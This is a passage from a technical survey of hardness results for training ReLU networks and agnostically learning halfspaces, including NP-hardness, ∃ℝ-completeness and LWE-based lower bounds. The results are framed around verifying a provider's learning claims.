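Some later papers credit Blum and Rivest with proving that ReLU networks are NP-hard to train, but Goel and colleagues found it unclear how Blum and Rivest's theorem would imply this. The theorem covers threshold neurons, which output one of two values, while a ReLU can output any non-negative number, so the geometry is different. The theorems for ReLU networks mostly concern real-valued outputs and squared error. Hardness results for continuous neurons go back at least to 1995, when DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag proved in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions* that it is NP-hard to train a three-node network with one particular continuous activation function.

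If a single ReLU can fit the data perfectly, linear programming can find weights that do so in polynomial time. The weighted sum must equal y for each point with a positive label y and be at most 0 for each point with label 0, and these constraints are linear in the weights.

If no perfect fit exists, finding the best one is NP-hard. Manurangsi and Reichman (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, proved this by a reduction from set cover, in which the task is to choose at most k sets from a list so that together they contain every element. The ReLU has one weight for each set, and the intended values are −1 for a chosen set and 0 for the others. The training points impose two types of condition, where [z]₊ stands for z or zero, whichever is larger:

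- for each element, [1 + the sum of the weights of the sets that contain it]₊ = 0, which holds if the solution includes at least one of those sets;
- for each set, [γ + its weight]₊ = γ for a tiny number γ, which fails if the solution includes the set and then costs γ² in squared error.

Two extra inputs supply the constants 1 and γ. Suppose the sets are A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3}. Choosing A and B gives the weights −1, −1 and 0. The condition for element 2 becomes [1 − 1 − 1]₊ = [−1]₊ = 0. A ReLU outputs 0 for every negative sum, so covering an element twice adds no error. The conditions for elements 1 and 3 also hold. Only the conditions for A and B fail, and the total error is 2γ². An uncovered element would add far more error than that, so the error can be at most kγ² exactly when k sets are enough to cover every element.

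Goel and colleagues, whose paper incorporates this work, also show that it is NP-hard to approximate the minimum squared error of a single ReLU, even within a factor almost polynomial in the size of the data. A multiplicative guarantee with a constant α is therefore no easier to achieve if ε is small enough.

With two or more ReLUs, training is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists. Goel and colleagues prove this for networks that add or subtract the outputs of k ReLUs, for every fixed k ≥ 2. They start from the problem of colouring the elements of a ground set with k colours so that no subset in a given collection has only one colour. With two colours, this is set splitting again. Each ReLU stands for a colour. For each element, one training point requires the outputs to add up to 1, so at least one ReLU has a positive weight for that element. The element takes the colour of such a ReLU.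 For each subset, one training point requires the outputs to add up to 0. If every element of a subset had the same colour, that colour's ReLU would have positive weights for all of them, and its output would be positive.

The earlier example also works here with the signs of the weights reversed. The ReLUs with weights (1, −3, −3) and (−3, 1, 1) output 1 and 0, respectively, on the first element's point, and 0 and 1 on the points of the other two elements. On (1, 1, 1) their weighted sums are −5 and −1, so both output 0, as required. Further points ensure that the network adds all the outputs and subtracts none of them.

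*Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (Boob, Dey and Lan, 2018) replaces all three threshold neurons in Blum and Rivest's architecture with ReLUs. It proves that deciding whether the resulting network can fit labels of 0 and 1 exactly is NP-hard. The reduction starts from the problem of finding two hyperplanes that confine all the points with label 1 to one quadrant, and it adds two inputs and 12 points.

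None of these theorems covers the provider's network exactly. That network passes the outputs of 20 ReLUs to a threshold unit, and the client counts wrong labels instead of measuring squared error. Hardness does not automatically carry over from one activation function or loss to another, so a sceptic would have to adapt one of the reductions to prove hardness for this exact class. With squared error, the step from training to learning also requires the reduction to guarantee a large enough gap between solvable and unsolvable instances, because losses are no longer multiples of 1/m.

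### How the prover's time grows with the accuracy

NP-hardness doesn't give a running time. Goel and colleagues obtain more precise bounds for a version of the problem in which each ReLU's weight vector has length at most 1. They first give an algorithm that tries every combination of which ReLUs are active (have a positive weighted sum) and which output 0 on each training point. There are about 2^(km) combinations for k ReLUs and m points, and each one leaves a convex optimization problem that standard methods solve efficiently. If the input vectors also have length at most 1, on the order of k⁴/ε² training points are enough for learning, so the running time is 2^O(k⁵/ε²) multiplied by a polynomial in the number of inputs to the network.

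For fixed k and ε, this is a polynomial-time proper agnostic learner, so a doubly efficient protocol isn't ruled out if the tolerance stays fixed. But the constant is enormous because the exponent includes k⁵/ε², which is 1.28 billion when k = 20 and ε = 0.05.

The dependence on ε is close to the best possible. Goel and colleagues prove two lower bounds, each under its own assumption:

- For a single ReLU and arbitrary labels, no algorithm runs in time 2^o(1/ε²) times a polynomial, that is, with an exponent that grows more slowly than 1/ε². This assumes that no subexponential algorithm can approximate the densest-subgraph problem within any constant factor. In that problem, the task is to choose a given number of vertices in a graph with as many edges as possible between them. Goel and colleagues introduced this assumption themselves and argue that refuting it would take an algorithmic breakthrough.
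- For two or more ReLUs that fit the data perfectly, no algorithm runs in time 2^o(1/ε) times a polynomial. This rests on the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption. It holds that no subexponential algorithm can distinguish satisfiable logical formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses.

The exponents differ because a small deviation from the best ReLU adds less squared error when that ReLU fits the labels perfectly. Finding a ReLU whose outputs are all within δ of the best one's takes time roughly 2^(1/δ²). If the best ReLU fits perfectly, a deviation of δ adds only δ² to the squared error, so δ can be as large as √ε and the time is about 2^(1/ε). If the best ReLU is off by 1 on a point, a further deviation of δ raises the squared error from 1 to (1 + δ)², an increase of about 2δ, so δ has to be about as small as ε and the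 time rises to about 2^(1/ε²). The hard training sets for a single ReLU are built so that even the best ReLU is wrong by a constant amount.

These bounds separate proper from improper learning. An earlier algorithm by Goel and other colleagues learns a single ReLU agnostically in time 2^O(1/ε) times a polynomial, but it outputs a modified low-degree polynomial, not a ReLU. At ε = 0.05, if the constants in the exponents were 1, the improper learner's running time would include a factor of 2^20, about a million, while a proper learner's would include a factor of 2^400, more than 10^120. Requiring that the verifier receive an actual ReLU therefore increases the honest prover's running time.

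### Optimal weights that nobody can write down

Membership in NP helps verification because a prover can send the weights and a verifier can check them on the training points. For some networks with real-valued weights, training is probably not in NP. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that training is complete for the class ∃ℝ (the existential theory of the reals). This class contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP, and most experts believe it is strictly larger.

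Their networks have one hidden layer, three outputs and neurons that output the weighted sum of their inputs, but the connections are chosen to make training difficult. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) proved in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* that training is also ∃ℝ-complete without specially chosen connections. Their result holds for fully connected networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLUs and two outputs, even when the question is whether a perfect fit exists.

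The reduction represents each real variable as the slope of one segment of the network's output. A hidden ReLU bends the output along a line, and suitable training points fix everything about the output except that slope. Where several segments overlap, their contributions add up, so a training point there can enforce a condition such as X + Y = Z. A network with two outputs can also enforce X·Y = 1, because both outputs bend along the same lines, which makes their slopes depend on each other nonlinearly. Sums and inverses are enough to express any system of polynomial equations and inequalities.

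These constraints can also force irrational weights. The conditions X = Y + Y and X·Y = 1 imply 2Y² = 1, so Y is 1/√2 or −1/√2. A training set that encodes these two conditions has a perfect fit, but no network with rational weights achieves it. Bertschinger and colleagues prove more generally that for every algebraic number (a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients), some training set requires that number to express the optimal weights. A prover could not send irrational weights as a finite string of digits.

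This matters less for PAC verification than it might seem, because the verifier accepts a tolerance ε and rounded weights may be good enough. However, Bertschinger and colleagues know of no proof that approximate training is in NP. They also write that, as far as they know, ∃ℝ-hardness of training has no direct implications for learning. Abrahamsen and colleagues argue that their theorem helps to explain why solvers for NP-complete problems have not replaced gradient methods in training. But they concede that real networks use numbers of 32 bits or fewer, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't imply practical hardness. In the running example each weight has 32 bits, so the training problem for that class is in NP. The complexity of training also depends on the number of outputs. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single real-valued output, training is NP-complete even with exact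 real weights.

For other activation functions, the problem may be harder still. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such results, notes that training might be undecidable for functions that involve exponentials, meaning that no algorithm would always give the right answer. *Why ReLU?* (2026) analyses the training of deep networks in a model of computation that counts bits.

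### Few inputs or few neurons

In the reductions by Blum and Rivest, Goel and colleagues, and Boob and colleagues, the number of inputs grows, so a designer might hope to avoid them by restricting a protocol to data with few inputs. An algorithm by Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee seems to support this. It trains a network with n inputs, k hidden ReLUs and one output to optimality on m points in time about 2^k·m^(nk), which is polynomial in m when n and k are fixed.

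Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, showed that even with just two inputs, deciding whether k ReLUs can fit the data perfectly is NP-hard if k may grow with the data. They reduce from a logic problem that asks whether exactly one variable can be made true in every three-variable clause. On a plane, four ReLUs can form a ridge of height 1 along a straight strip, with zero everywhere else. For each clause, the training points force one ridge that can run in any of three directions, one for each variable the clause could pick as its true one. For each variable, they force one ridge with two possible directions, which stand for true and false. Another point, with label 1, sits wherever a clause's ridge for some variable would cross that variable's "false" ridge. Heights add up, so exactly one of the two ridges must pass through this point,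 which means that the clause picks the variable exactly when the variable is true. An instance with three clauses and five variables needs eight ridges, or 32 ReLUs.

Froese and Hertrich also considered the opposite restriction, a small fixed number of ReLUs. For four ReLUs and a perfect fit, they show that no algorithm runs in m^o(n) time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, so the exponent has to keep growing with the number of inputs. This hypothesis is a weaker assumption than the gap version above. Both hardness results have counterparts for threshold neurons.

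The table shows where the boundary runs for networks that add or subtract the outputs of hidden ReLUs.

| Inputs | Hidden ReLUs | Task | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 1 | Find a perfect fit | Polynomial time |
| Growing | 1 | Find the best fit | NP-hard |
| Growing | Fixed, 2 or more | Find a perfect fit | NP-hard |
| Fixed, 2 or more | Growing, but fewer than the data points | Find a perfect fit | NP-hard |
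| Fixed | Fixed | Find the best fit | Polynomial time, with an exponent that grows with both numbers |
| Any number | At least as many as the data points | Find a perfect fit | Polynomial time, if no input appears with two different labels |

If a provider claims that training is polynomial because the numbers of inputs and ReLUs are fixed, the client should ask for the actual running time. With n = 100 inputs, k = 20 ReLUs and m = 1,000 training points, m^(nk) is 1000^2000, or 10^6000.

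### What a larger network changes

The last row of the table follows from a construction that fits m points exactly with m ReLUs. Projecting the points onto a random direction almost surely gives m different positions on a line. The first ReLU becomes active just before the first position, with an output weight that fits the first label. Each later ReLU becomes active at the previous point's position, so it leaves the outputs at all earlier points unchanged, and its weight is set to fit the next label. Eleven ReLUs would therefore fit the 11 points of the worked example, although fitting them with three threshold neurons requires solving the set-splitting instance.

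This construction memorizes the labels, including any wrong ones, so it gives no guarantee for fresh examples from a large population, though in practice large networks trained by gradient descent often do well on them. But it shows why the step from training to learning works only for proper learners. In that step, the distribution is uniform on m known points, and an improper learner could store them in a table.

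Blum and Rivest give an example in which the larger class also helps with learning. Training their network is still NP-complete if the output neuron computes XOR and inputs may take three values. Each of the two hidden neurons compares a linear expression with a threshold, and XOR gives label 1 when the two comparisons disagree. They disagree when the product of two linear expressions is negative, and that product is a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products. So a single threshold neuron that receives the pairwise products as extra inputs can fit any data that the XOR network can, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. For 100 inputs there are 5,050 products, counting squares, so learning requires more examples, but still only polynomially many. In the realizable case, an honest prover can therefore be efficient for this class if it may return a classifier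 from the larger class. With noisy labels the method fails, because finding the best single halfspace is then NP-hard too.

A provider might train a large network first and then shrink it until it belongs to the class. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of hidden neurons that exactly reproduces a given network's function is also NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, even if the function is zero outside a bounded region and has limited slope. The theorem covers only exact reproduction, so approximate shrinking might still be feasible.

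Goel and colleagues constructed their worst-case training sets to encode combinatorial problems, and so call them "pathological". A client's data are unlikely to resemble these sets. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) contributes to the search for restrictions under which training is tractable.

To rule out improper protocols, a sceptic needs a different kind of assumption. Goel and colleagues cite a known result that basing the hardness of improper learning on P ≠ NP alone would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. The hierarchy is an infinite sequence of complexity classes starting with P and NP, and most complexity theorists believe its levels are all different. Theorems against improper learners therefore rest on cryptographic or similar assumptions.

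## Checking a single halfspace for cryptographic hardness

The smallest neural network is a single threshold neuron, which computes a halfspace. Hardness results for this neuron carry over to larger networks. If a class H contains every halfspace, its best member has a loss no higher than the best halfspace's. A classifier whose loss is at most ε above that of the best member of H is therefore also at most ε above the best halfspace's. So an agnostic learner for H is also an agnostic learner for halfspaces, though it may be improper because it can output any member of H.

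The provider's networks with 20 hidden ReLUs include every halfspace. One hidden ReLU outputs a positive number exactly when its weighted sum is positive, and the output unit can test for this and give the other 19 zero weight. A theorem that rules out improper learners for halfspaces therefore also applies to the provider.

### Clean labels and corrupted labels

Most papers on halfspaces write the two labels as +1 and −1. A halfspace with weights w and threshold t classifies an example (x, y) correctly when y·(w·x − t) is positive, where w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. This condition is linear in w and t, so if some halfspace fits all the data, linear programming finds one in polynomial time.

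A few wrong labels can make the conditions contradictory, and linear programming then reports only that no solution exists. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, trying every set of 50 examples to discard would take about 10^85 linear programs. Random errors are manageable because they average out. Blum and colleagues showed that a variant of the perceptron, a halfspace algorithm from the 1950s, works when labels are flipped independently at a fixed rate. In agnostic learning, the wrong labels may instead form a misleading pattern. According to *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015), the best efficient algorithms for arbitrary distributions beat random guessing only if opt is at most about log(n)/n, which is about 0.1% for 10,000 inputs.

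### The NP-hardness of beating a coin toss

Either the halfspace that labels every input positive or the one that labels every input negative is right on at least half of any data set. Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006), in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, showed that for every constant ε > 0, even if some halfspace is right on a fraction 1 − ε of the examples, it is NP-hard to find one that is right on a fraction 1/2 + ε. Guruswami and Raghavendra independently proved the same theorem that year, and their version holds even if every input coordinate is 0 or 1. The best earlier result, by Bshouty and Burroughs, had ruled out only algorithms that come within a factor of 84/85 of the highest possible agreement.

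Feldman and colleagues begin with systems of linear equations over the real numbers. They prove that even if some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies 1%, and the same holds for any other constants. To move to halfspaces, they replace each equation a·w = b with two inequalities, a·w < b + δ and a·w > b − δ, for a small δ. A w that solves the equation satisfies both inequalities, and a w that misses by δ or more satisfies exactly one. Each inequality acts as a labelled example, because a halfspace fits an example when its weights satisfy a linear inequality. If some w solves 99% of the equations, a halfspace fits at least 99% of the examples. If every w misses at least 99% of the equations by δ or more, no halfspace fits more than (1 + 0.01)/2, or 50.5%, of the examples. The proof therefore needs systems whose unsatisfied equations fail by a clear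 margin, and most of it is devoted to constructing them.

Later papers strengthened the theorem by simplifying the pattern in the data or by allowing a richer output:

- *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that finding a halfspace with 1/2 + ε agreement is NP-hard even if a monomial, which is an AND of some of the inputs or their negations, fits a fraction 1 − ε.
- Bhattacharyya (2017), in *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds*, lets the learner output the sign of a polynomial of any constant degree.
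- Ghoshal and Saket (2019), in *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces*, let it output any function of a constant number of halfspaces, and the problem remains NP-hard even if an AND fits almost all the data.

The theorem by Ghoshal and Saket settles the proper version of the provider's problem, which the theorems about training left open. Twenty halfspaces determine which of the 20 ReLUs are active. For each of the 2^20 possible combinations of active ReLUs, the output unit compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, which is one more halfspace. The label therefore depends on at most 2^20 + 20 halfspaces. The theorem applies because this number stays fixed as the number of inputs grows. So even if an AND is right on 99% of the data, it is NP-hard to find a network with 20 hidden ReLUs that is right on 51%. For arbitrary data, an efficient protocol that must return such a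 network is as unlikely as one for the three-node network, even with a fixed tolerance of 0.05 and any constant α.

### Why NP-hardness covers only restricted outputs

All these theorems restrict what the learner may output because their proofs depend on the restriction. The reduction produces data in which either some halfspace fits 99% of the examples or no halfspace fits more than 51%. A proper learner succeeds in the first case and must fail in the second, so checking its accuracy solves the original NP-hard problem. An improper learner might return a large decision tree that fits 90% of the examples in both cases, so its accuracy would not distinguish them.

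To rule out improper learners, a proof needs data on which every efficiently computable classifier fails. Data labeled by fair coin tosses has this property. The proof must then assume that no efficient algorithm can distinguish data with random labels from data that some halfspace fits well. This assumption concerns randomly drawn instances and is stronger than P ≠ NP.

Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, asked whether P ≠ NP could still be enough. They showed that large classes of reductions cannot prove this unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, including Karp reductions, the kind that Blum and Rivest used for set splitting. Their theorem is a barrier to familiar methods, but a proof of some other form remains conceivable.

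A learner that memorizes its data fits random labels perfectly, so Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz used far more examples than the learner can read. They draw the learner's examples from a huge list and then measure its output on the whole list. If the learner reads at most a million bits, counting both its examples and its own coin tosses, it can output at most 2^1,000,000 different classifiers. By Hoeffding's inequality, one fixed classifier agrees with at least 51% of m random labels with probability at most exp(−m/5000). For m = 5 billion, multiplying this probability by the number of possible classifiers gives a bound of about 10^−133,000. The learner therefore almost certainly fails to reach 51% agreement on random labels, whatever form its output takes.

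### Assuming that random XOR formulas look random

The first hardness results for improper agnostic learning of halfspaces were weak. Feldman and colleagues derived one from the security of the Ajtai–Dwork cryptosystem, a lattice-based encryption scheme, but it applies only when opt is very close to 1/2. Several other results ruled out a loss of opt + ε but, as Daniely points out, left open whether an algorithm could achieve a loss of 1.001 times opt.

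Daniely closed this gap under an assumption about random XOR formulas. A K-XOR formula is a list of constraints on n variables with values +1 and −1. Each constraint involves K variables, some of them negated, and specifies whether the number of −1s among the resulting values must be odd or even. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, Gaussian elimination finds one. In a long random formula, the best assignment satisfies only about half of the constraints. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random formula from one in which some assignment satisfies a fixed fraction, greater than one half, of the constraints, even with n^(c·√K·log K) constraints for some constant c. The best known algorithms need about n^(K/2) constraints, which is far more when K is large. With K = 10,000 and c = 1, the exponent is about 920 in the assumption and 5,000 for the algorithms.

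The reduction turns each constraint into a labelled example. With equal probability, it either keeps the constraint as it is and labels it +1, or negates one variable and labels it −1. A random formula then yields random labels. If instead some assignment satisfies 99% of the constraints, it predicts 99% of the labels. But the assignment predicts by computing an XOR, which is not a halfspace, so the reduction needs a further step.

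That step works because the XOR of K values depends only on their sum. The sum of 10,000 random values of +1 and −1 has a standard deviation of 100, so it almost always lies between −460 and 460. The sum is always even, which leaves 461 possible values in that range, and a polynomial of degree 460 can take the correct value at each. If the products of up to 460 inputs are added as inputs, this polynomial becomes a weighted sum, and its sign is a halfspace. The reduction also checks that the formula has the statistical regularities of a random one, because otherwise the sum might often fall outside the range.

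Under the assumption, for every constant η > 0 and every c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a loss of 1/2 − 1/n^c, even if opt is at most η and all inputs are +1 or −1. Therefore, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a loss of α·opt for any constant α. For example, if α = 100 and opt is 0.1%, the loss would have to be at most 10%, which is far better than any efficient algorithm can guarantee. A stronger version of the assumption, in which K grows slowly with n, gives the same conclusion for an opt that shrinks towards zero.

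### Assuming that lattice problems are hard in the worst case

Random XOR formulas are a natural source of hard problems, but cryptographers have more confidence in lattice problems. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. The approximate shortest vector problem is to decide whether the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice is shorter than a given length or longer than it by a large factor. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, assumes only that this problem, or a close relative of it, is hard in the worst case. An efficient learner could be used to solve the problem on every lattice, including the most difficult.

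His construction for arbitrary distributions places the data in thin parallel slabs, evenly spaced along a secret direction, with labels that alternate from slab to slab. The data are Gaussian in every other direction. Earlier researchers had proved, from the lattice assumption, that such slabs are hard to distinguish from an ordinary Gaussian cloud, so the labels look like coin tosses to anyone who does not know the direction. Knowing the direction makes the data easy to classify, because a polynomial in the position along it changes sign between neighbouring slabs and errs only in some of the outermost slabs, which contain few points. As in the XOR reduction, supplying products of the inputs as new inputs turns this polynomial into a halfspace.

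The result closely matches Daniely's. No efficient algorithm achieves a loss noticeably below 1/2, although opt tends to zero as the number of inputs grows. Nearly all the data in this construction are free of noise, so the problem can be hard even when few labels are corrupted.

The new inputs are products of the original ones, so they are not Gaussian. A protocol that covers only Gaussian inputs therefore needs a separate theorem for them.

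### Hiding a direction in the labels of Gaussian data

*Embedding Hard Learning Problems into Gaussian Space* (Klivans and Kothari, 2014) gave the first hardness result for Gaussian inputs that covers improper learners. It assumes that learning parities with noise is hard when the hidden subset is small, and shows that learning a halfspace then takes at least n^Ω(log(1/ε)) time, where Ω marks a lower bound up to a constant factor. With n = 100, ε = 0.05 and constants ignored, this is only about a million steps. The bound cannot be improved using the same instances, because an algorithm with roughly that running time solves them.

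*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2023) proves a much stronger bound. It starts from learning with errors (LWE), a problem that underlies much of lattice cryptography. LWE has a secret vector of whole numbers modulo q. Each sample consists of a random vector x and a number, which is the sum of x's entries weighted by the secret, plus a small random error, modulo q. If q = 17, the secret is (3, 5) and x = (4, 2), the weighted sum is 12 + 10 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17, and an error of 1 changes it to 6. Without errors, Gaussian elimination would recover the secret from a few samples. The task in LWE is to distinguish samples with errors from samples in which the number is chosen at random.

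Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that no algorithm can do this in time 2^(n^β) for any β < 1. Such an algorithm would also be a breakthrough for the lattice problem behind LWE, for which the fastest known method takes 2^O(n) time.

Their reduction has five steps.

1. It converts LWE into a continuous version. Each x is now a standard Gaussian vector with n coordinates, and the secret s is a direction, a vector of length 1. The second number is s·x plus a tiny error, reduced modulo a small number T, so it lies between 0 and T. In the random version of the problem, this number is uniform between 0 and T and independent of x.
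2. It leaves x unchanged and replaces the second number by a label. The label is +1 if the number is at most T/2 and −1 otherwise.
3. If the samples come from the random version, the labels are fair coin tosses. Every classifier then has a loss of 1/2.
4. If the samples contain a secret, the labels form stripes perpendicular to s. Each stripe is T/2 wide, and the labels alternate between +1 and −1. The distribution of x is the same as before, so the secret direction is present only in the way the labels depend on x.
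5. It runs the supposed learner on these examples and measures the loss of the output on fresh ones.

Step 5 works only if some halfspace does better than guessing on the striped labels. A halfspace has a single boundary and the data have many stripes, so its advantage can only be small. To show that this advantage exists, Diakonikolas and colleagues compare two halfspaces with boundaries in the same positive stripe. One predicts +1 where s·x is greater than T/6, and the other predicts +1 where s·x is less than T/3. They agree only in the band between T/6 and T/3, where both predict +1 and are almost always right because the band lies well inside a positive stripe. Everywhere else exactly one of them is right, so their losses sum to about 1 minus the probability of the band.

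For T = 0.6, the band runs from 0.1 to 0.2 and contains 3.9% of a standard Gaussian distribution. The two losses add up to about 0.961, so at least one of the halfspaces has a loss of about 0.480 or less. An agnostic learner with ε = 0.01 would then return a classifier with a loss of at most about 0.490. On random labels, every classifier has a loss of 0.5. About 80,000 fresh examples are enough to tell these two values apart with 95% confidence, which would solve the LWE problem. The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's form, so the theorem covers improper learners.

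### The exact exponents

The width of the stripes determines which tolerances the theorem covers. In the standard continuous problem, T is about 1/√n, so the best halfspace beats guessing by only about 1/√n, and a learner with a larger ε need not find it. Tiegel's proof for Gaussian inputs works at this scale. Diakonikolas and colleagues improved an earlier reduction by Gupte and colleagues to reach larger tolerances. They start from LWE secrets with only about k nonzero entries, which allows T to be about 1/√(k·log n). A sparse secret is easier to find, because searching over the possible positions takes roughly n^k steps instead of 2^n. Under the LWE assumption, no algorithm can find it in n^O(k^β) steps for any β < 1.

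Since ε is about 1/√(k·log n), k is about 1/(ε²·log n). This gives the final theorem. For all constants c > 0 and a < 2, if ε is at most 1/(log n)^(1/2 + c), then agnostic learning of halfspaces with Gaussian inputs takes time at least

min{ n^Ω(1/(ε·√log n)^a), 2^(n^0.99) }.

The second term is there because a brute-force search always succeeds in about 2^n time, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent.

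If we ignore constants and let a equal 2, the first term is n^(1/(ε²·ln n)), which equals e^(1/ε²) because n^(1/ln n) is e. This exceeds every fixed power of n only if 1/ε² grows faster than ln n. The theorem therefore rules out polynomial time only when ε shrinks faster than 1/√log n, and not when ε is constant.

Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, showed that halfspaces through the origin are also hard to learn, unlike the proof above, which uses two halfspaces whose boundaries miss the origin. They consider the halfspace that predicts +1 whenever s·x is positive. The striped labels form a square wave along s, which they split into sine waves to calculate how well the halfspace matches it. The stripe next to the boundary on each side gives the halfspace a small advantage, because a Gaussian distribution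 is densest at the centre and the stripes further out nearly cancel. Under the same type of LWE assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm reaches opt + 1/(log n)^(1/2 + c), where opt is now the error of the best halfspace through the origin.

### What the best algorithm costs

The best known algorithm for Gaussian inputs is polynomial regression, which Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, introduced. It searches among polynomials because finding the best polynomial is a linear program, whereas finding the best halfspace is not. It works as follows:

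1. Draw a large sample and choose a degree d.
2. For each example, compute all products of up to d inputs.
3. Find the polynomial p of degree d with the smallest average distance |p(x) − y| from the labels.
4. Choose the threshold t between −1 and 1 for which the sign of p(x) − t makes the fewest errors on the sample, and output that classifier.

Suppose some polynomial of degree d differs from the best halfspace by τ on average. Its average distance from the labels is then at most 2·opt + τ, because the halfspace's prediction is 2 away from the label whenever it is wrong. The polynomial p the algorithm finds is at least as close to the labels, apart from sampling error. If the threshold t were drawn at random between −1 and 1, the probability of an error on (x, y) would be at most half of |p(x) − y|. The average error over all thresholds is therefore at most opt + τ/2, and the best threshold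 does at least as well as the average.

Under Gaussian inputs, a polynomial of degree on the order of 1/τ² is enough to approximate any halfspace, so the algorithm takes n^O(1/ε²) time. With n = 100 and constants ignored, n^(1/ε²) is about 10^22 for ε = 0.3 and 10^800 for ε = 0.05. The actual number of coefficients is smaller. A polynomial in 100 variables has about 5 × 10^14 coefficients at degree 11 (ε = 0.3) and about 10^107 at degree 400 (ε = 0.05), and the latter is still far too many to compute.

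The table compares this cost with the lower bounds for Gaussian inputs. All the lower bounds cover improper learners.

| Source | Assumption | Time to reach a loss of opt + ε |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues (polynomial regression) | None | At most n^O(1/ε²) |
| Klivans and Kothari | Sparse parities are hard to learn with noise | At least n^Ω(log(1/ε)) |
| Tiegel | Lattice problems are hard in the worst case | At least n^Ω(1/(ε^(2−β)·log(1/ε))) for any β > 0, with ε near 1/√n |
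| Diakonikolas and colleagues | LWE takes nearly exponential time | At least n^Ω(1/(ε·√log n)^a) for any a < 2, with ε below about 1/√log n |

The last lower bound is still below the running time of polynomial regression. At ε = 0.3, e^(1/ε²) is only about 67,000, so the theorem alone is no evidence that a provider with 100 inputs would need 10^22 steps. The two roughly match for statistical query algorithms, which use data only through approximate averages. Any such algorithm needs either exponentially many averages or one that is accurate to about n^(−1/ε²), and estimating an average that precisely would take roughly n^(1/ε²) random examples or more. Polynomial regression can run on averages alone, so a faster algorithm would have to use the data in a different way.

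Recent work has not produced one. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) calls polynomial regression the "standard (and de facto only) choice" for efficient agnostic learning under assumptions about the distribution.

Polynomial regression is improper because it outputs the sign of a polynomial. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) adds a step that returns a halfspace. Its algorithm uses the slopes of the fitted polynomial to build a matrix that measures how strongly the polynomial varies in each direction. It then tests a fine grid of halfspaces whose boundaries are perpendicular to directions in a chosen subspace. An honest prover that is required to output a halfspace can therefore do so for Gaussian inputs, but it must still run the regression first.

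### Which protocols these theorems rule out

If a protocol's class contains all halfspaces and its promise covers arbitrary data, no efficient honest prover exists under the assumptions of Daniely or Tiegel. This holds even if the prover may return any efficiently computable classifier and the guarantee is only α·opt + ε, for some constant α and ε below 1/2. Feldman's simulation shows that membership queries don't help either. Even a prover that already has the best halfspace cannot be efficient, because the hard data are indistinguishable from data with random labels. The provider with 20 hidden ReLUs promises to handle whatever data the client has, and it cannot keep that promise efficiently on all such data.

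Double efficiency requires a running time polynomial in both n and 1/ε. For Gaussian inputs, the LWE theorem rules out every protocol that reaches opt + ε in that time. It does not rule out protocols for halfspaces with a fixed ε, because the verifier can run polynomial regression on her own examples. At ε = 0.05, this takes time polynomial in n with an exponent of about 400. A large enough constant α > 1 allows much faster algorithms. The theorem also leaves open what a prover could do with membership queries, because LWE samples come with random inputs and the reduction cannot label inputs that the learner chooses.

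A protocol designer can also exclude the hard cases by restricting opt. In the striped data, the best halfspace is barely better than guessing. Tiegel notes that the same is true in every lower bound then known for Gaussian inputs, and it is also true in Huang and Juba's construction. None of these theorems applies to a protocol that guarantees completeness only for Gaussian inputs on which some halfspace has a loss below 10%. The restriction doesn't help for arbitrary distributions, because the hard cases there have an opt close to zero.

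There is also evidence of hardness for another fixed distribution, in which inputs are uniformly random strings of +1 and −1. Kalai and colleagues designed polynomial regression for this distribution as well as for Gaussian inputs. Tiegel recounts that an algorithm for it that ran in n^O(1/ε^(2−β)) time for some β > 0 would also learn noisy parities in time about 2^O(n^(1−β/2)), much faster than any known method.

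The striped labels also make it hard to fit a single ReLU with squared error. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that some ReLU has a small correlation with the stripes, so its squared error is slightly below 1, whereas no ReLU has an error below 1 on random labels. For ε below 1/(log n)^(2 + c) and any constant a < 1/2, fitting takes at least the smaller of n^Ω(1/(ε·log² n)^a) and 2^(n^0.99) time. This is consistent with the algorithm by Goel and colleagues that learns a ReLU in time 2^O(1/ε) times a polynomial, because that algorithm requires input vectors of length at most 1. A standard Gaussian vector with 100 coordinates has a length of about 10.

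## Checking for hardness in networks with one or two hidden layers

If some halfspace labels every example correctly, linear programming finds one, so a single threshold neuron is hard to learn only when some labels are corrupted. But networks with one hidden layer can be hard to learn even when opt = 0.

### Intersections of halfspaces

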